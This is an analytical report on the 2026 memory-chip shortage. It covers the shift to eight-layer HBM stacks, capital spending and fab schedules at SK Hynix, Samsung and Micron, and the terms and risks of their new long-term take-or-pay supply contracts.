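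The reports grew more definite over the following weeks. In late August, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of eight-layer HBM4 for its current Vera Rubin platform (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). By 8 September, it was reportedly moving Rubin Ultra towards eight layers too (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*).

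How much memory an accelerator loses depends on the memory generation as well as the stack height. A 12-layer HBM4 stack holds 36 gigabytes (GB), according to *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E*. A 12-layer HBM4E stack holds 48 GB, according to *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (Mujtaba, 2026). Each layer therefore holds 3 GB in HBM4 and 4 GB in HBM4E. The table assumes eight stacks on each accelerator.

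| Type of stack | One stack | Eight stacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM4, 12 layers | 36 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM4, 8 layers | 24 GB | 192 GB |
| HBM4E, 12 layers | 48 GB | 384 GB |
| HBM4E, 8 layers | 32 GB | 256 GB |

These totals fit the reported designs. Vera Rubin has 288 GB per GPU, and Nvidia has tested Rubin Ultra samples with 192 GB and 256 GB, according to a report by The Information that 권 (2026) cites in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*.

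Within one generation of memory, using shorter stacks lets suppliers equip more accelerators with the same number of DRAM chips. An accelerator with eight 12-layer stacks uses 96 chips, while one with eight 8-layer stacks uses 64, so the chips for 100 accelerators would be enough for 150. Shorter stacks also tend to have better yields and are easier to cool. Each stack can still have the same connection to the processor, so the accelerator loses memory capacity but not necessarily speed. An AI model that no longer fits has to be split across more accelerators.

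Moving from 12-layer HBM4 to eight-layer HBM4E saves much less. It cuts layers by a third but bits by only 11%, because each HBM4E chip holds more. If both generations fit the same number of bits on a wafer, the maker also needs only 11% fewer wafers. The saving would be even smaller if the trade ratio rises with HBM4E, as comments from Micron and Samsung suggest it will.

SK Hynix sees the shift from 12-layer to 8-layer HBM stacks as a sign of how far demand exceeds supply. On its October call, it said customers were asking for more stacks with fewer layers so they could build more accelerators from a limited amount of memory. Their requests came to more than twice what it could supply (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"*). The company did not expect the shift to reduce long-term demand for HBM, partly because the larger HBM4E chips would make up for much of the reduction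 in layers (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

If a memory maker puts the same number of DRAM chips into eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones, it needs 50% more base dies and has 50% more stacks to test. SK Hynix said its plans already included the extra base dies and assembly work. Nvidia would also need more processors and advanced packaging to turn the extra stacks into accelerators.

Buyers of ordinary servers have behaved similarly, which supports SK Hynix's reading. Mehrotra said in June that customers were limiting growth in memory per server to ship more machines. But the "more than twice" figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a customer that can't get enough HBM from one maker can ask all three to cover the same shortfall.

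Shortage is also only one reason for the change. Wang's August report mentions heat and packaging yields, and TrendForce points to doubts about whether 12-layer HBM4E will be ready in time. Wang's September report shows that cost matters too. If customers find that their accelerators work well enough with less memory, some may stay with eight layers even after HBM becomes easier to get. Total HBM demand would then fall unless they bought enough extra accelerators to make up the difference.

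## What SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are spending on new capacity

Eight-layer stacks and finer processes get more out of existing factories, but a large increase in output needs new ones. In 2026 SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all raised their budgets to build them. Their latest plans for the year total about $120 billion, roughly a sixth of what the four hyperscalers planned to spend. The total is approximate because it includes Samsung's foundry business and because Micron's figure covers a financial year that ended in early September.

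SK Hynix and Samsung budget in won, and 10 trillion won was worth about $7.5 billion at the late-October exchange rate in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026).

### SK Hynix

SK Hynix spent 30.2 trillion won in 2025, a record at the time. It forecast what Newsquawk's *SK Hynix (000660 KS) expects a considerable increase in capex during 2026* called a "considerable increase" for 2026, but gave no amount. On its 29 January investor call, the company said it could keep capex at around 30% of revenue because sales were also likely to rise sharply, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix eyes ‘overwhelming dominance’ in HBM4 competition* (2026).

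A company that follows a ratio like this can spend more in good years and has to cut back in bad ones. In 2026 the ratio soon stopped limiting SK Hynix's spending. Thirty per cent of the company's revenue from January to September would have been 71 trillion won. *SK하이닉스 설비투자 올해 3분기까지 31조원…사상 최대 규모* (이, 2026) reports that it spent 31.2 trillion, already more than in the whole of 2025.

On 29 July, Song Hyun-jong, head of SK Hynix's corporate centre, forecast investment for the year in the high 40 trillions of won, according to *SK하이닉스 "올해 투자 40조원 후반 예상"…용인 1기 팹 2027년 가동* (권, 2026). Bits&Chips' *SK Hynix raises annual chip investment to record $31B* more cautiously reports a rise of about 50% to at least 45 trillion won. At 30% of revenue, even a budget of 49 trillion won would have implied sales of only about 163 trillion for the year. SK Hynix's sales reached 236.5 trillion won in nine months,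 so in January it evidently expected far lower sales than it got.

SK Hynix has to spend about 15–18 trillion won in the fourth quarter to bring its total for the year to the high 40 trillions. *SK하이닉스, 상반기 설비투자 18.3조·연구개발 6조...반도체 투자 가속* (권, 2026) gives a first-half figure of 18.3 trillion, which suggests the company spent about 13 trillion in the third quarter. A record fourth quarter is plausible because the company is equipping one factory and finishing another. A small shortfall would more likely be due to late deliveries than a change of plan.

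On 28 October SK Hynix announced that its capex would rise considerably again in 2027. The money will go to machines for advanced processes, the first factory at Yongin, south of Seoul, and infrastructure in Korea and abroad, according to 董. The company gave no amount and will decide on one after weighing how much demand customers have committed to, how profitable the investment looks and how efficiently it can use the money, Edaily (2026) reports in *"내년 투자 규모 확대…투자 단계적 집행"*.

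### Samsung

On 30 October 2025, three months before the hyperscalers published their January plans, Samsung said it would sharply raise capital spending in 2026, according to Reuters' *Samsung beefs up advanced chip output* (2025). Its capital spending for 2025 came to 52.7 trillion won, including 47.5 trillion for the chip division.

Samsung's *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026) describes the chip division's spending as mainly for moving to advanced processes and upgrading existing lines. *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026) reports that in 2026 the company was investing to expand production capacity for next-generation memory and to prepare advanced foundry processes. That suggests a shift from improving old lines towards adding capacity, although the descriptions are too short to show how large it was.

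On 29 October 2026 Samsung put its capital spending for the year at 84.4 trillion won (about $64 billion), 60% more than in 2025. The chip division accounts for about 76.8 trillion won of this, up 62%, according to 鲍 (2026) in *三星电子Q3营收再创新高，季度营业利润首次破百万亿韩元，但净利仍低于预期*. Samsung had spent 56.9 trillion won by the end of September. The plan looks realistic because the 27.5 trillion left for the last quarter is close to the 26.9 trillion Samsung paid for property and equipment in the third.

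The 76.8 trillion won covers Samsung's whole chip division, which includes memory, the foundry and its own processor designs. The foundry is a large expense because it is preparing a factory in Taylor, Texas, and has a contract worth about $16.5 billion to make chips for Tesla until 2033. Samsung's published totals don't separate memory from the rest, so comparing 76.8 trillion won with SK Hynix's figure in the high 40 trillions exaggerates how much more Samsung is investing in memory. Some of the foundry spending also helps memory supply, because the foundry makes the base dies for Samsung's HBM4.

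Samsung had no idle memory capacity, because its memory lines ran for 100% of their available hours from January to September, as 박 reports from the company's filing.

### Micron

Micron's plans are the easiest to follow because it gave an amount at every stage. Its fiscal 2026 ran from September 2025 to 3 September 2026. The company expected to spend $18 billion that year, according to the *Earnings call transcript* that Investing.com published in September 2025. In December it raised the figure to about $20 billion.

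The biggest jump came in March 2026, when Micron said it would spend more than $25 billion. Bloomberg's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported that analysts had expected $22.4 billion and that the news overshadowed a generally good sales forecast. Micron's last figure for the year was about $27 billion. All these amounts are net of government incentives, so the factories and machines cost somewhat more than Micron spends on them.

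Much of Micron's spending came late in its fiscal year. Micron (2026) reported net capex of $7.1 billion for the quarter that ended around the start of June. According to 鲍, it generated $44.0 billion of cash from operations and $33.2 billion of free cash flow in the next quarter, which implies capex of about $10.8 billion. Subtracting both quarters from the full-year total leaves only about $9 billion for the first half.

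Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half. The year's total should exceed $50 billion, nearly double that of fiscal 2026. In March the company told investors to expect an increase of more than $10 billion, but by the end of September its guidance implied an increase of at least $23 billion. Mark Murphy, the chief financial officer, said Micron was spending more because long-term contracts let it see future demand clearly enough and because factories on empty sites need an early start.

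### When the new sites should produce

The table lists the main projects in order of their next important date.

| Site | Maker | Product | Schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M15X, Cheongju | SK Hynix | DRAM, mainly for HBM4 | full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| Singapore packaging plant | Micron | HBM assembly | first output in early 2027 |
| Yongin, first factory | SK Hynix | DRAM | first clean room in February 2027 |
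| Idaho, first new factory | Micron | DRAM | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Micron | DRAM | meaningful shipments in mid-2027 |
| Pyeongtaek, fifth line | Samsung | memory | start in 2028 (target from November 2025) |
| Singapore, new factory | Micron | NAND | first output in the second half of 2028 |
| Japan, factory extension | Micron | DRAM | first output in late 2028 |
| Idaho, second new factory | Micron | DRAM | first wafers in late 2028 |
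| M17, Cheongju | SK Hynix | NAND | first clean room in December 2028 |
| Yongin, second factory (Y2) | SK Hynix | HBM and other DRAM | first clean room in June 2029 |
| New York, first factory | Micron | DRAM | first wafers in 2030 |

Micron's dates are mostly for its first wafers, while SK Hynix's are for the opening of a clean room, before it has installed the production machines. SK Hynix wants to move machines into Yongin quickly after February 2027, but installation and wafer processing will take months more, so Yongin is unlikely to ship much before the second half of 2027. For the same reason, Y2 probably won't add much before 2030.

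Samsung's schedule is the least certain. In November 2025 it decided to go ahead with a fifth production line at Pyeongtaek, its main memory site, south of Seoul. It set the 2028 target then, before most of the increases in this section, so it may have changed the date since.

Micron's Japanese extension will probably add less memory than a new factory of the same size, because Micron is building it to support the move to finer processes. The Singapore packaging plant assembles HBM but makes no DRAM. Micron expected the plant to contribute from 2027 (*Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025), and a year later work on its clean room was ahead of schedule.

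M15X, Tongluo and the first factories in Yongin and Idaho can all raise DRAM output during 2027. A larger group of projects starts after a gap of about a year, in 2028, much of it in the second half. New factories need several quarters to build up volume, so most of this second group won't affect supply until 2029 or later, whatever happens to demand in the meantime.

### Approved projects and long-range pledges

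News reports often put very different kinds of spending commitment side by side. SK Hynix alone announced three large sums in the summer of 2026: its budget for the year, 54.3 trillion won approved by its board, and a pledge of 1,100 trillion won.

SK Hynix's board approval is the firmest evidence of new factories. *SK Hynix Bets $38B On New Fabs* (Lilly, 2026) reports that on 7 August the directors approved 35.2 trillion won for Y2 and 19.1 trillion for M17, about $38 billion in total at the time. The company plans to start building M17 in February 2027 and Y2 that July. It will spend the money over several years, and most of it will be included in the annual budgets for 2027 and later, so adding the full 54.3 trillion won to those budgets would count most of it twice.

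*SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* reports that SK Hynix pledged on 29 June to invest 1,100 trillion won at three Korean sites "over the coming decades" (Wang, 2026). Yongin would get 600 trillion, Cheongju 100 trillion and a new site in the southwest 400 trillion. The pledge is a much looser commitment than the two approved factories, which make up about 5% of the total. At the 2026 rate, spending the full amount would take about 23 years.

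The pledge is part of a government-backed plan under which SK Hynix and Samsung would together invest about $2.1 trillion by 2040, according to Bits&Chips. If SK Hynix had to spend all its 1,100 trillion won by then, it would need to average nearly 80 trillion won a year from 2027. It could manage that if memory sales stay anywhere near their 2026 level, but would find it very hard if they fall back to the level of 2025, when its total revenue was 97 trillion won.

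On its July call, SK Hynix described the large pledges as a way to secure infrastructure it may need later, and said it had decided on no new sites beyond those already announced, as 권 reports. It also declined to commit to new production in the United States or Japan, according to *SK Hynix keeps US and Japan expansion options open* (Hsiao, 2026). Its decisions there will depend on the business case, infrastructure, local suppliers and customers' needs.

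As part of the pledge, SK Hynix now aims to finish the first clean room of its fourth Yongin factory in 2033, 12 years earlier than previously planned. Preparing land, power and water early lets the company build quickly if demand holds up, but it can still decide not to build the later factories.

The government-backed plan aims to roughly double South Korea's memory production capacity within five years, which is growth of about 15% a year. The research firm Omdia, whose projections SK Hynix cites, expects demand for both DRAM and NAND to grow by 19% a year from 2025, reaching about 2.4 times its 2025 level by 2030. If the plan's target is measured in wafers, finer processes could make up the difference by putting more bits on each wafer. If it is measured in bits, Korean output would grow more slowly than Omdia's forecast of demand even if the plan fully succeeded.

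### Bank of America's estimate for 2028

Bank of America estimated in July 2026 that SK Hynix might add only a sixth of its planned new memory capacity by 2028, according to TechNews' *實際產能僅計畫 1/6？* (2026). The bank argued that the expansion figures circulating in the market were unrealistic and that SK Hynix would struggle to meet them on schedule. It concluded that people who expected a flood of new memory were too optimistic.

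SK Hynix's schedule supports the direction of this estimate. Only M15X and the first Yongin factory can add much DRAM by the end of 2028. The board approved two more factories, M17 and Y2, after the bank's report, but M17 will open its first clean room in December 2028 and Y2 in June 2029.

The size of the shortfall is harder to judge, because the estimate of "a sixth" depends heavily on which projects are counted as part of the plan. Only a small share of all the factories SK Hynix has announced can be ready by 2028, but the share is much larger if only projects due by then are counted. The estimate casts more doubt on the most ambitious capacity figures than on the company's published dates.

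Two weeks after the bank's estimate became public, SK Hynix told investors that it was bringing forward mass production at M15X and preparing to raise output at Yongin early, as 박 and 권 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스, 영업이익률 76% 역대 최고…AI 메모리로 수익성 '신기록'*. This could bring some capacity online sooner than a pessimistic forecast assumes, though SK Hynix was not responding directly to the bank. The company's October argument that extra factories add proportionately less supply was closer to the bank's view.

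### Spending compared with revenue

Capital intensity, the share of annual revenue that a company spends on buildings and machines (capex), fell by almost half or more at all three makers.

| Maker | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SK Hynix | 31% (30.2tn of 97.2tn won) | 13% (31.2tn of 236.5tn won, January–September) |
| Samsung, chip division | about 36% (47.5tn of about 130tn won) | 15% (52.8tn of 356.3tn won, January–September) |
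| Micron, fiscal years | about 37% ($13.8bn of $37.4bn) | about 20% ($27bn of $133.2bn) |

Samsung's 2025 figure uses an estimate of roughly 130 trillion won for the chip division's revenue. Memory brought in 104.1 trillion won that year. The division's other chips brought in about 20 trillion in the first nine months of 2026, which is about 27 trillion over a full year. The comparison starts from 2025, a fairly good year in which AI demand had already raised sales and SK Hynix's revenue grew by 46.8% (The Korea Times, 2026). The fall in capital intensity would look even larger against a weak year for memory.

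Capital spending rose more slowly than revenue at every maker. Samsung's chip division planned to spend 62% more in 2026, while its sales in the first nine months more than quadrupled from a year earlier. Micron roughly doubled its capital spending, while its revenue rose to about 3.5 times its earlier level.

Most of the extra revenue came from higher prices, which bring in more money without any new machines, so these ratios don't show that the makers are investing cautiously. Samsung's average memory price from January to September was about 3.7 times the 2025 average. At 2025 prices, its memory sales of 336.3 trillion won would have been about 91 trillion, and the division's total revenue, including other chips, would have been about 111 trillion. The same capex would have been 48% of that revenue, up from about 36% in 2025.

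This calculation is rough because part of the higher average price reflects a shift towards more expensive products such as HBM. The true constant-price figure is probably somewhat below 48%, but the gap is wide enough to support the conclusion that Samsung's spending rose more slowly than its revenue and faster than its output.

The low ratios also depend on prices staying high. If SK Hynix's sales fell back to their 2025 level, a budget of 48 trillion won would equal about half of its revenue.

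Money was clearly not the main limit on investment in 2026, as all three companies could have paid for more factories. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for the year, roughly twice its capex. Samsung expects to return 90–110 trillion won, also more than it will spend on factories and equipment. Micron intends to return all its excess cash over time, mostly by buying its own shares, and to increase those purchases from 9 December 2026. Some mixture of two things limited investment: clean rooms and machines take years to prepare, and the companies had doubts about demand after the factories open. Their accounts alone don't show how much each mattered.

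Micron's capex has already stopped falling as a share of revenue. It was about 17% of revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 and about 20% in the fourth. The company forecasts revenue of $61.5 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2027. If second-quarter revenue is the same, the $25 billion of capex planned for the first half will again be about 20% of revenue. Micron expects to spend more in the second half, so its capex could start to grow faster than its sales unless prices or shipments keep rising quickly.

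### Whether the January plans caused the increases

Meta and Microsoft reported on the afternoon of 28 January in the United States, which was the morning of 29 January in Korea. SK Hynix and Samsung held their calls later that morning and promised to spend more. This timing does not by itself show that the memory makers set their budgets in response to the hyperscalers' plans.

A company cannot plan a year of construction and machine purchases in a few hours. Large companies also report their results in the same few weeks of each quarter, so announcements like these come close together whether or not one causes another.

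In October 2025 SK Hynix said that it had sold all its chips for 2026, according to Reuters. A day later Kim Jaejune, an executive in Samsung's memory business, told analysts that "customers' demand for the next year will exceed our supply" even after the planned expansion. Samsung had by then found buyers for all the HBM it planned to make in 2026, and it was considering still more capacity because new requests kept coming in.

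Han Dong-hee, an analyst at SK Securities, described the industry in January as one where "orders come first and capacity expansion follows", The Korea Times reported. His description fits the timing better than the view that suppliers expanded in response to the January guidance. The hyperscalers had to arrange supply before they could spend their 2026 budgets, so their suppliers learned about much of the demand before investors did. The guidance then made its scale public.

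The hyperscalers' orders were a large part of the demand that the memory makers saw in 2025, and their January announcements may also have encouraged the memory makers' later spending increases. Micron's capex rose by about $13 billion between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. It had announced about $6 billion of that rise by December 2025, before any of the four hyperscalers gave its January guidance, so the guidance could have influenced only the other $7 billion.

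The January plans could have raised Micron's spending that year by at most that $7 billion, and probably raised it by less. Micron also received new orders, signed contracts and bought its Taiwanese site during those months, and it would have done at least some of this anyway. SK Hynix and Samsung did not give spending figures early enough for a similar calculation.

The budgets for 2027 are more clearly linked to the hyperscalers' plans. When SK Hynix announced its larger budget in October, it cited market forecasts that cloud companies' capex would grow by more than 60% in 2027 and that the power capacity approved for data centres would more than double, according to 董. Samsung likewise expected spending on AI infrastructure to accelerate in 2027 and the shortage to worsen. By then both companies had seen the hyperscalers raise their 2026 guidance twice and had time to plan around it.

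## Long-term supply contracts and customer deposits

A company that starts building a memory factory in 2026 will sell nearly all of the factory's output after 2028, when demand may be far higher or lower than it is now. In 2026 Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung began to pass part of that risk to their biggest customers by signing contracts, typically for five years, in which the customer agrees to buy a set volume and often pays a deposit.

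### The older agreements

Large buyers have traditionally negotiated DRAM and flash prices with the makers each quarter. Many also had long-term agreements (LTAs), but most were loose promises about the next year's volume, at market prices. Customers ordered more in good times and less in bad ones, and prices and profits swung with their orders, as 박 recounts in *삼성전자 계약부채 8.5조 급증…글로벌 고객, 메모리 '선점'* (2026).

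HBM is a partial exception, because makers and customers usually settle its price and volume about a year ahead. 권 reports that by October 2026 Samsung had sold all the HBM it planned to make in 2027, at its target prices.

Older supply agreements gave memory makers little protection in the last two downturns. Cloud companies built up stocks of memory during the shortage of 2017 and 2018, then used those stocks and bought less when prices began to fall. Micron's revenue dropped from $30.4 billion in fiscal 2018 to $23.4 billion in fiscal 2019.

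In 2021 Micron told investors that annual volume agreements covered over three quarters of its revenue, up from about a tenth five years earlier. Its revenue still halved in the next downturn, from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023. SK Hynix announced in October 2022 that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half and make fewer low-profit products, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Proud of Cost Competitiveness... "No Memory Production Cuts"*.

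These figures don't show how often customers bought less than they had promised, because the makers did not publish that information. But Micron's revenue could have fallen sharply even if every customer had bought the full amount. If an agreement fixes only the volume and the price halves, the customer pays half as much for the same number of chips.

In March 2026 Micron described its new contracts as "different from prior LTAs" (long-term agreements) in its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). The main differences are that many of the new contracts limit how far the price can move, and that customers have to back their commitments with money.

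### Micron's terms

Micron has disclosed the most about its contracts, which it calls Strategic Customer Agreements. It had signed 16 by 24 June: four with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and nine with smaller companies in the car industry. The car-industry contracts generally last three years and the others typically five, until the end of 2030. According to Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), the 16 agreements cover about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume over the period.

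The contracts are take-or-pay, and the largest ones also have a price band. Their ceiling for existing products is the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Micron has not disclosed the floor, but Mehrotra said it would give the company a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods) well above the peak of any earlier cycle. Krish Sankar, an analyst on the call, put the earlier peak at about 60–62%. Micron's gross margin that quarter was about 85%.

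By the end of September, Micron had 26 agreements, 鲍 reports. The minimum revenue under them had risen from about $100 billion to about $150 billion, and customers' deposits and other financial commitments had risen from $22 billion to $32 billion. Micron expects the agreements to bring in more than 35% of its revenue until 2030. A quarter of that revenue has no fixed price terms, and Micron and its customers will negotiate it regularly at market prices. Defined price terms therefore apply to a little over a quarter of Micron's expected revenue.

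The minimum is also small beside Micron's current business. Spread evenly to the end of 2030, the $150 billion comes to about $35 billion a year, which is a little over half the revenue Micron forecast for a single quarter in the autumn and well below its planned capital spending for fiscal 2027. Micron expects to earn much more than the minimum, which is based on the lowest price and volume in each contract and excludes sales at market prices. But the minimum is the part that customers can't avoid without breaking their contracts, and it would not pay for the new factories by itself.

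### How the three makers compare

| | Micron | SK Hynix | Samsung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of figures | 30 September | 28 October | 29 October |
| Signed | 26 agreements | 14 customers | 10 large customers, with 10 more in talks |
| Usual term | five years; three for the car industry | five years | five years, with yearly talks on adding another |
| Share of business | over 35% of revenue until 2030 | over 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | target of 60–70% of capacity in 2030 |
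| Price terms | mostly a floor and a ceiling; a quarter of contract revenue at market prices | price bands | floors for mainstream products; other terms vary |
| Deposits | $32bn of commitments, mostly cash | yes, total undisclosed | yes, total undisclosed |

The percentages are hard to compare because Micron's is a share of revenue and the other two are shares of capacity. Samsung's is also a target. In July, Samsung had signed five customers and was close to signing five more. It told investors that those ten would "easily" take its contracts to 60–70% of planned capacity (Samsung, 2026). In October, with ten customers signed, it said only that reaching 60–70% of its 2030 capacity was becoming more likely (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*). Samsung may have raised its plans for 2030, or the newer contracts may be smaller than it expected. Either way, the share it has signed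 is probably below 60%.

Samsung has not named its customers. Money Today's *Samsung Electronics Accumulates 168 Trillion Won in Cash…Memory Leads, Foundry Revives* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the first five, and Fortune (2026) suggests that Meta and Oracle are the other two. If these reports are correct, some of the hyperscalers' reported purchase commitments are for these contracts. By October, makers of phones, cars and network equipment were also asking Samsung for contracts.

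### "Effectively sold out" until 2029

On its October call, SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM capacity until 2029 was "effectively sold out". 董 explains that the phrase covers both volumes in signed contracts and volumes customers were still negotiating. SK Hynix's shares rose by almost 11% on the day of the call.

SK Hynix's signed long-term contracts covered a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The rest still depended on talks or shorter agreements, though some of it was fairly firm because the company had already settled 2027 HBM prices and volumes with its main customers. SK Hynix gave no figure for 2029, but it plans to keep a similar share under contract in later years.

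SK Hynix considers the volumes under negotiation very likely to become orders, since they come from customers' specific purchasing plans. That is reasonable while customers want more than twice what it can supply, because another buyer would replace any that dropped out. If demand fell sharply, though, no other buyers would be waiting and customers could leave the talks without owing anything, so SK Hynix would have to rely on the half already signed for protection.

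*Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked* (Shaik, 2026) reported in late November that customers had reserved most of Samsung's output through 2029. This was a news report, not a company figure, and Samsung's own October count separated signed customers from those still in talks. A month earlier, *Chinese tech giants seek 10-year memory chip contracts with Samsung* (Shaik, 2026) reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance wanted ten-year deals. Such requests are good evidence that buyers fear a long shortage, but they are not binding commitments to buy.

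Micron said in September that customers had committed to over 75% of its 2027 output. That is about twice the share of revenue it expects from long-term contracts, so shorter agreements probably account for much of the difference.

### A take-or-pay contract with a price band

Sankar estimated on the June call that a 64-gigabyte server memory module then sold for about $1,500, and that Micron's floor price for it might be about $700, or 47% of the market price. Mehrotra would not discuss specific prices.

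Micron's totals imply a similar floor. Its June minimum of $100 billion is about $22 billion a year until the end of 2030. Mehrotra said the contracts covered about 25% of revenue. If revenue stayed at the $50 billion forecast for the next quarter, that share would be $50 billion a year, and the minimum would be 44% of it. This check is rough because the $100 billion leaves out two of the 16 agreements and counts only the smallest volumes the customers could take.

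Suppose a cloud company agrees to buy one million of these modules a year, with a price floor of $700 and a ceiling of $1,500 per module.

| Market price | Contract price | Buyer pays the maker | Same modules at the market price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3,000 (doubles) | $1,500 | $1.5bn | $3.0bn |
| $1,500 (unchanged) | $1,500 | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |
| $750 (halves) | $750 | $750m | $750m |
| $375 (falls by three quarters) | $700 | $700m | $375m |

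If the market price doubles, the buyer saves $1.5 billion a year and the maker gives up the same amount. The maker would then earn more by selling the modules to someone else, so the buyer also depends on the maker to deliver the full volume. Micron has not said what it would owe a customer if it delivered less than agreed.

If the price halves to $750, it is still above the $700 floor, so the floor has no effect. The maker's revenue from the contract halves, as it would have under an older agreement. But the contract still protects the maker's sales volume. If the buyer now needs only 600,000 modules, it still has to pay for a million, which costs $750 million instead of $450 million. Unless it can resell or store the other 400,000, it pays the equivalent of $1,250 for each module it uses.

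The floor helps the maker only if the price falls by more than 53%. Reversing the roughly 3.7-fold rise in Samsung's average memory price since 2025 would take the $1,500 module to about $400. The floor would therefore protect the maker if prices returned to roughly their 2025 level, but a smaller fall could still halve its revenue. Mehrotra says that even at the floor, the contracts would be more profitable for Micron than the best quarter of any earlier boom.

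### What the deposits change

About $18 billion of the $22 billion that customers had promised Micron by June was cash. The rest was letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer does not. Micron can spend the cash freely but must return it as the two sides carry out the contract, mostly in the second half of the term. Murphy stressed that the deposits are not advance payments for chips.

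By the end of May Micron had received less than half a billion dollars of the $22 billion, and it expected about $10 billion more over the summer. Fortune (2026) incorrectly reported in June that Micron had already collected the full amount, and said that customers who cancelled would lose it. When Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked whether Micron could take the money if a customer cancelled, Murphy replied that the deposits reflected a binding commitment, but he did not say what would happen to them. It would be odd for the deposits to give Micron no security, but the company hasn't published the terms.

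The example shows roughly how strongly a deposit would bind a buyer. Micron's commitments in September came to about 21% of its minimum revenue. The buyer in the example owes at least $3.5 billion over five years, so its deposit at that rate would be about $750 million. If it could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money, the deposit costs it about $37 million a year, or $37 a module, which is a small amount to pay for protection against the price doubling.

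Suppose the market price falls to $400 with three years left. The buyer would pay $300 million a year more than the market price, or $900 million in all. If leaving the contract cost only the deposit, the buyer would save $150 million by leaving. At any market price above $450, it would do better to stay. Once Micron has returned half the deposit, leaving would save the buyer money at higher market prices too, so the deposit protects Micron least near the end of the contract.

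A real customer that broke its contract would risk more than its deposit. The maker could sue for the remaining minimum payments, and a company that needs a lot of memory can't easily risk its relationship with one of only three large suppliers.

Samsung similarly requires large advance payments, which it keeps for several years. By July it had received about a quarter of the agreed amount. The Investor's *Chipmaker posts record earnings as customers rush for long-term supply deals* confirms that the quarter refers to the agreed amount, although a TrendForce summary described the payments as covering a quarter of the contracted volume. Samsung does not disclose the total because of confidentiality agreements with its customers.

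Samsung's contract liabilities, money from customers for goods or services it has yet to provide, rose by 8.5 trillion won in the second quarter to 23.6 trillion. 박 inferred that the deposits were part of the reason. If they explained the whole rise, and if that was the one-fourth of the deposits Samsung had already received, the full amount would be about 34 trillion won, or roughly $26 billion. This is only a rough guess, because contract liabilities include advances for Samsung's other products and some deposits may appear elsewhere in the accounts.

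Deposits give the makers a cheap source of cash while they build. The $10 billion that Micron expected over the summer was close to its capex for the same quarter. Repaying the deposits could be harder, since many refunds would fall due between 2028 and 2030, when the new factories are starting up. Micron could easily repay $32 billion at its 2026 rate of profit, but that sum would exceed its entire revenue in a year like fiscal 2023.

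### Whether the contracts end the memory cycle

Mehrotra expects the agreements to "fundamentally transform" Micron's business, and Samsung and SK Hynix expect steadier earnings from theirs. Signed volumes are a better guide to demand than ordinary requests, because a customer has less reason to order the same chips from all three makers if it will have to pay all three. Samsung plans to build clean rooms first and install machines as demand develops, and firm orders should help it judge how many it needs.

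Some evidence already suggests that long-term contracts can slow a price rise. TrendForce's *Samsung Targets 60–70% Capacity Under LTAs* (2026) reports that agreements with several American cloud companies limit how much suppliers can charge them. Morningstar estimates that Samsung's DRAM prices rose by 42% in the second quarter, less than the 48% it had forecast. Morningstar's *Samsung* tentatively attributes the difference to long-term contracts. Nobody has yet seen how the contracts work when prices fall, which is the harder test.

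In a downturn, long-term contracts could make the rest of the market less stable. Suppose makers sell 100 units of memory, 50 of them under take-or-pay contracts, and demand then falls by 20%. If contract customers still take their 50 units, other sales have to fall from 50 to 30, a drop of 40%. Prices for those sales would probably fall further than they would have without the contracts. An even split is realistic, because analysts cited by TrendForce expect long-term agreements to cover nearly half of the world's DRAM capacity by 2027.

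If open-market prices fell, prices under many of the contracts would fall too. Contracts at market prices would adjust at once, while those with a price band would fall no further than the floor. The makers would keep more of their volume than in 2023, but they could still lose a large part of their revenue.

The contracts may also lead to more factories. Murphy gave them as one reason for Micron's higher capex, and each maker can use its own signed customers to justify building. Yet Micron's five-year contracts generally end in 2030, only a year or two after many of the new factories start production. If memory is plentiful by then, customers would have little reason to renew on the same terms. Micron has begun to address this by signing some agreements that run until 2031.

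Investors had similar doubts in July. On the day Samsung described its contracts, its shares ended slightly lower and SK Hynix's fell 5.6%. "Investors are questioning how long their record-high margins will be sustainable," Kim Seok-hwan of Mirae Asset Securities said in Reuters' *Samsung Sees Chip Shortage Extending To 2028, Touts Long-Term Supply Deals* (2026).

### What the two sides could still renegotiate

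Even if both sides honour a contract, some prices remain open. Micron's June price ceilings apply to existing products, and it will negotiate higher prices for newer ones, such as DDR6 and later generations of HBM. These could make up a large share of what customers buy by 2029. A 2026 contract may therefore fix volumes for five years but the prices of many products for only two or three.

Each year, Samsung and its customers can negotiate a one-year extension to their contracts, which gives Samsung about five years of future orders as long as customers keep extending. In October, many customers requested extensions well beyond what Samsung had expected. In a glut, a customer could decline to extend and let the remaining term run out.

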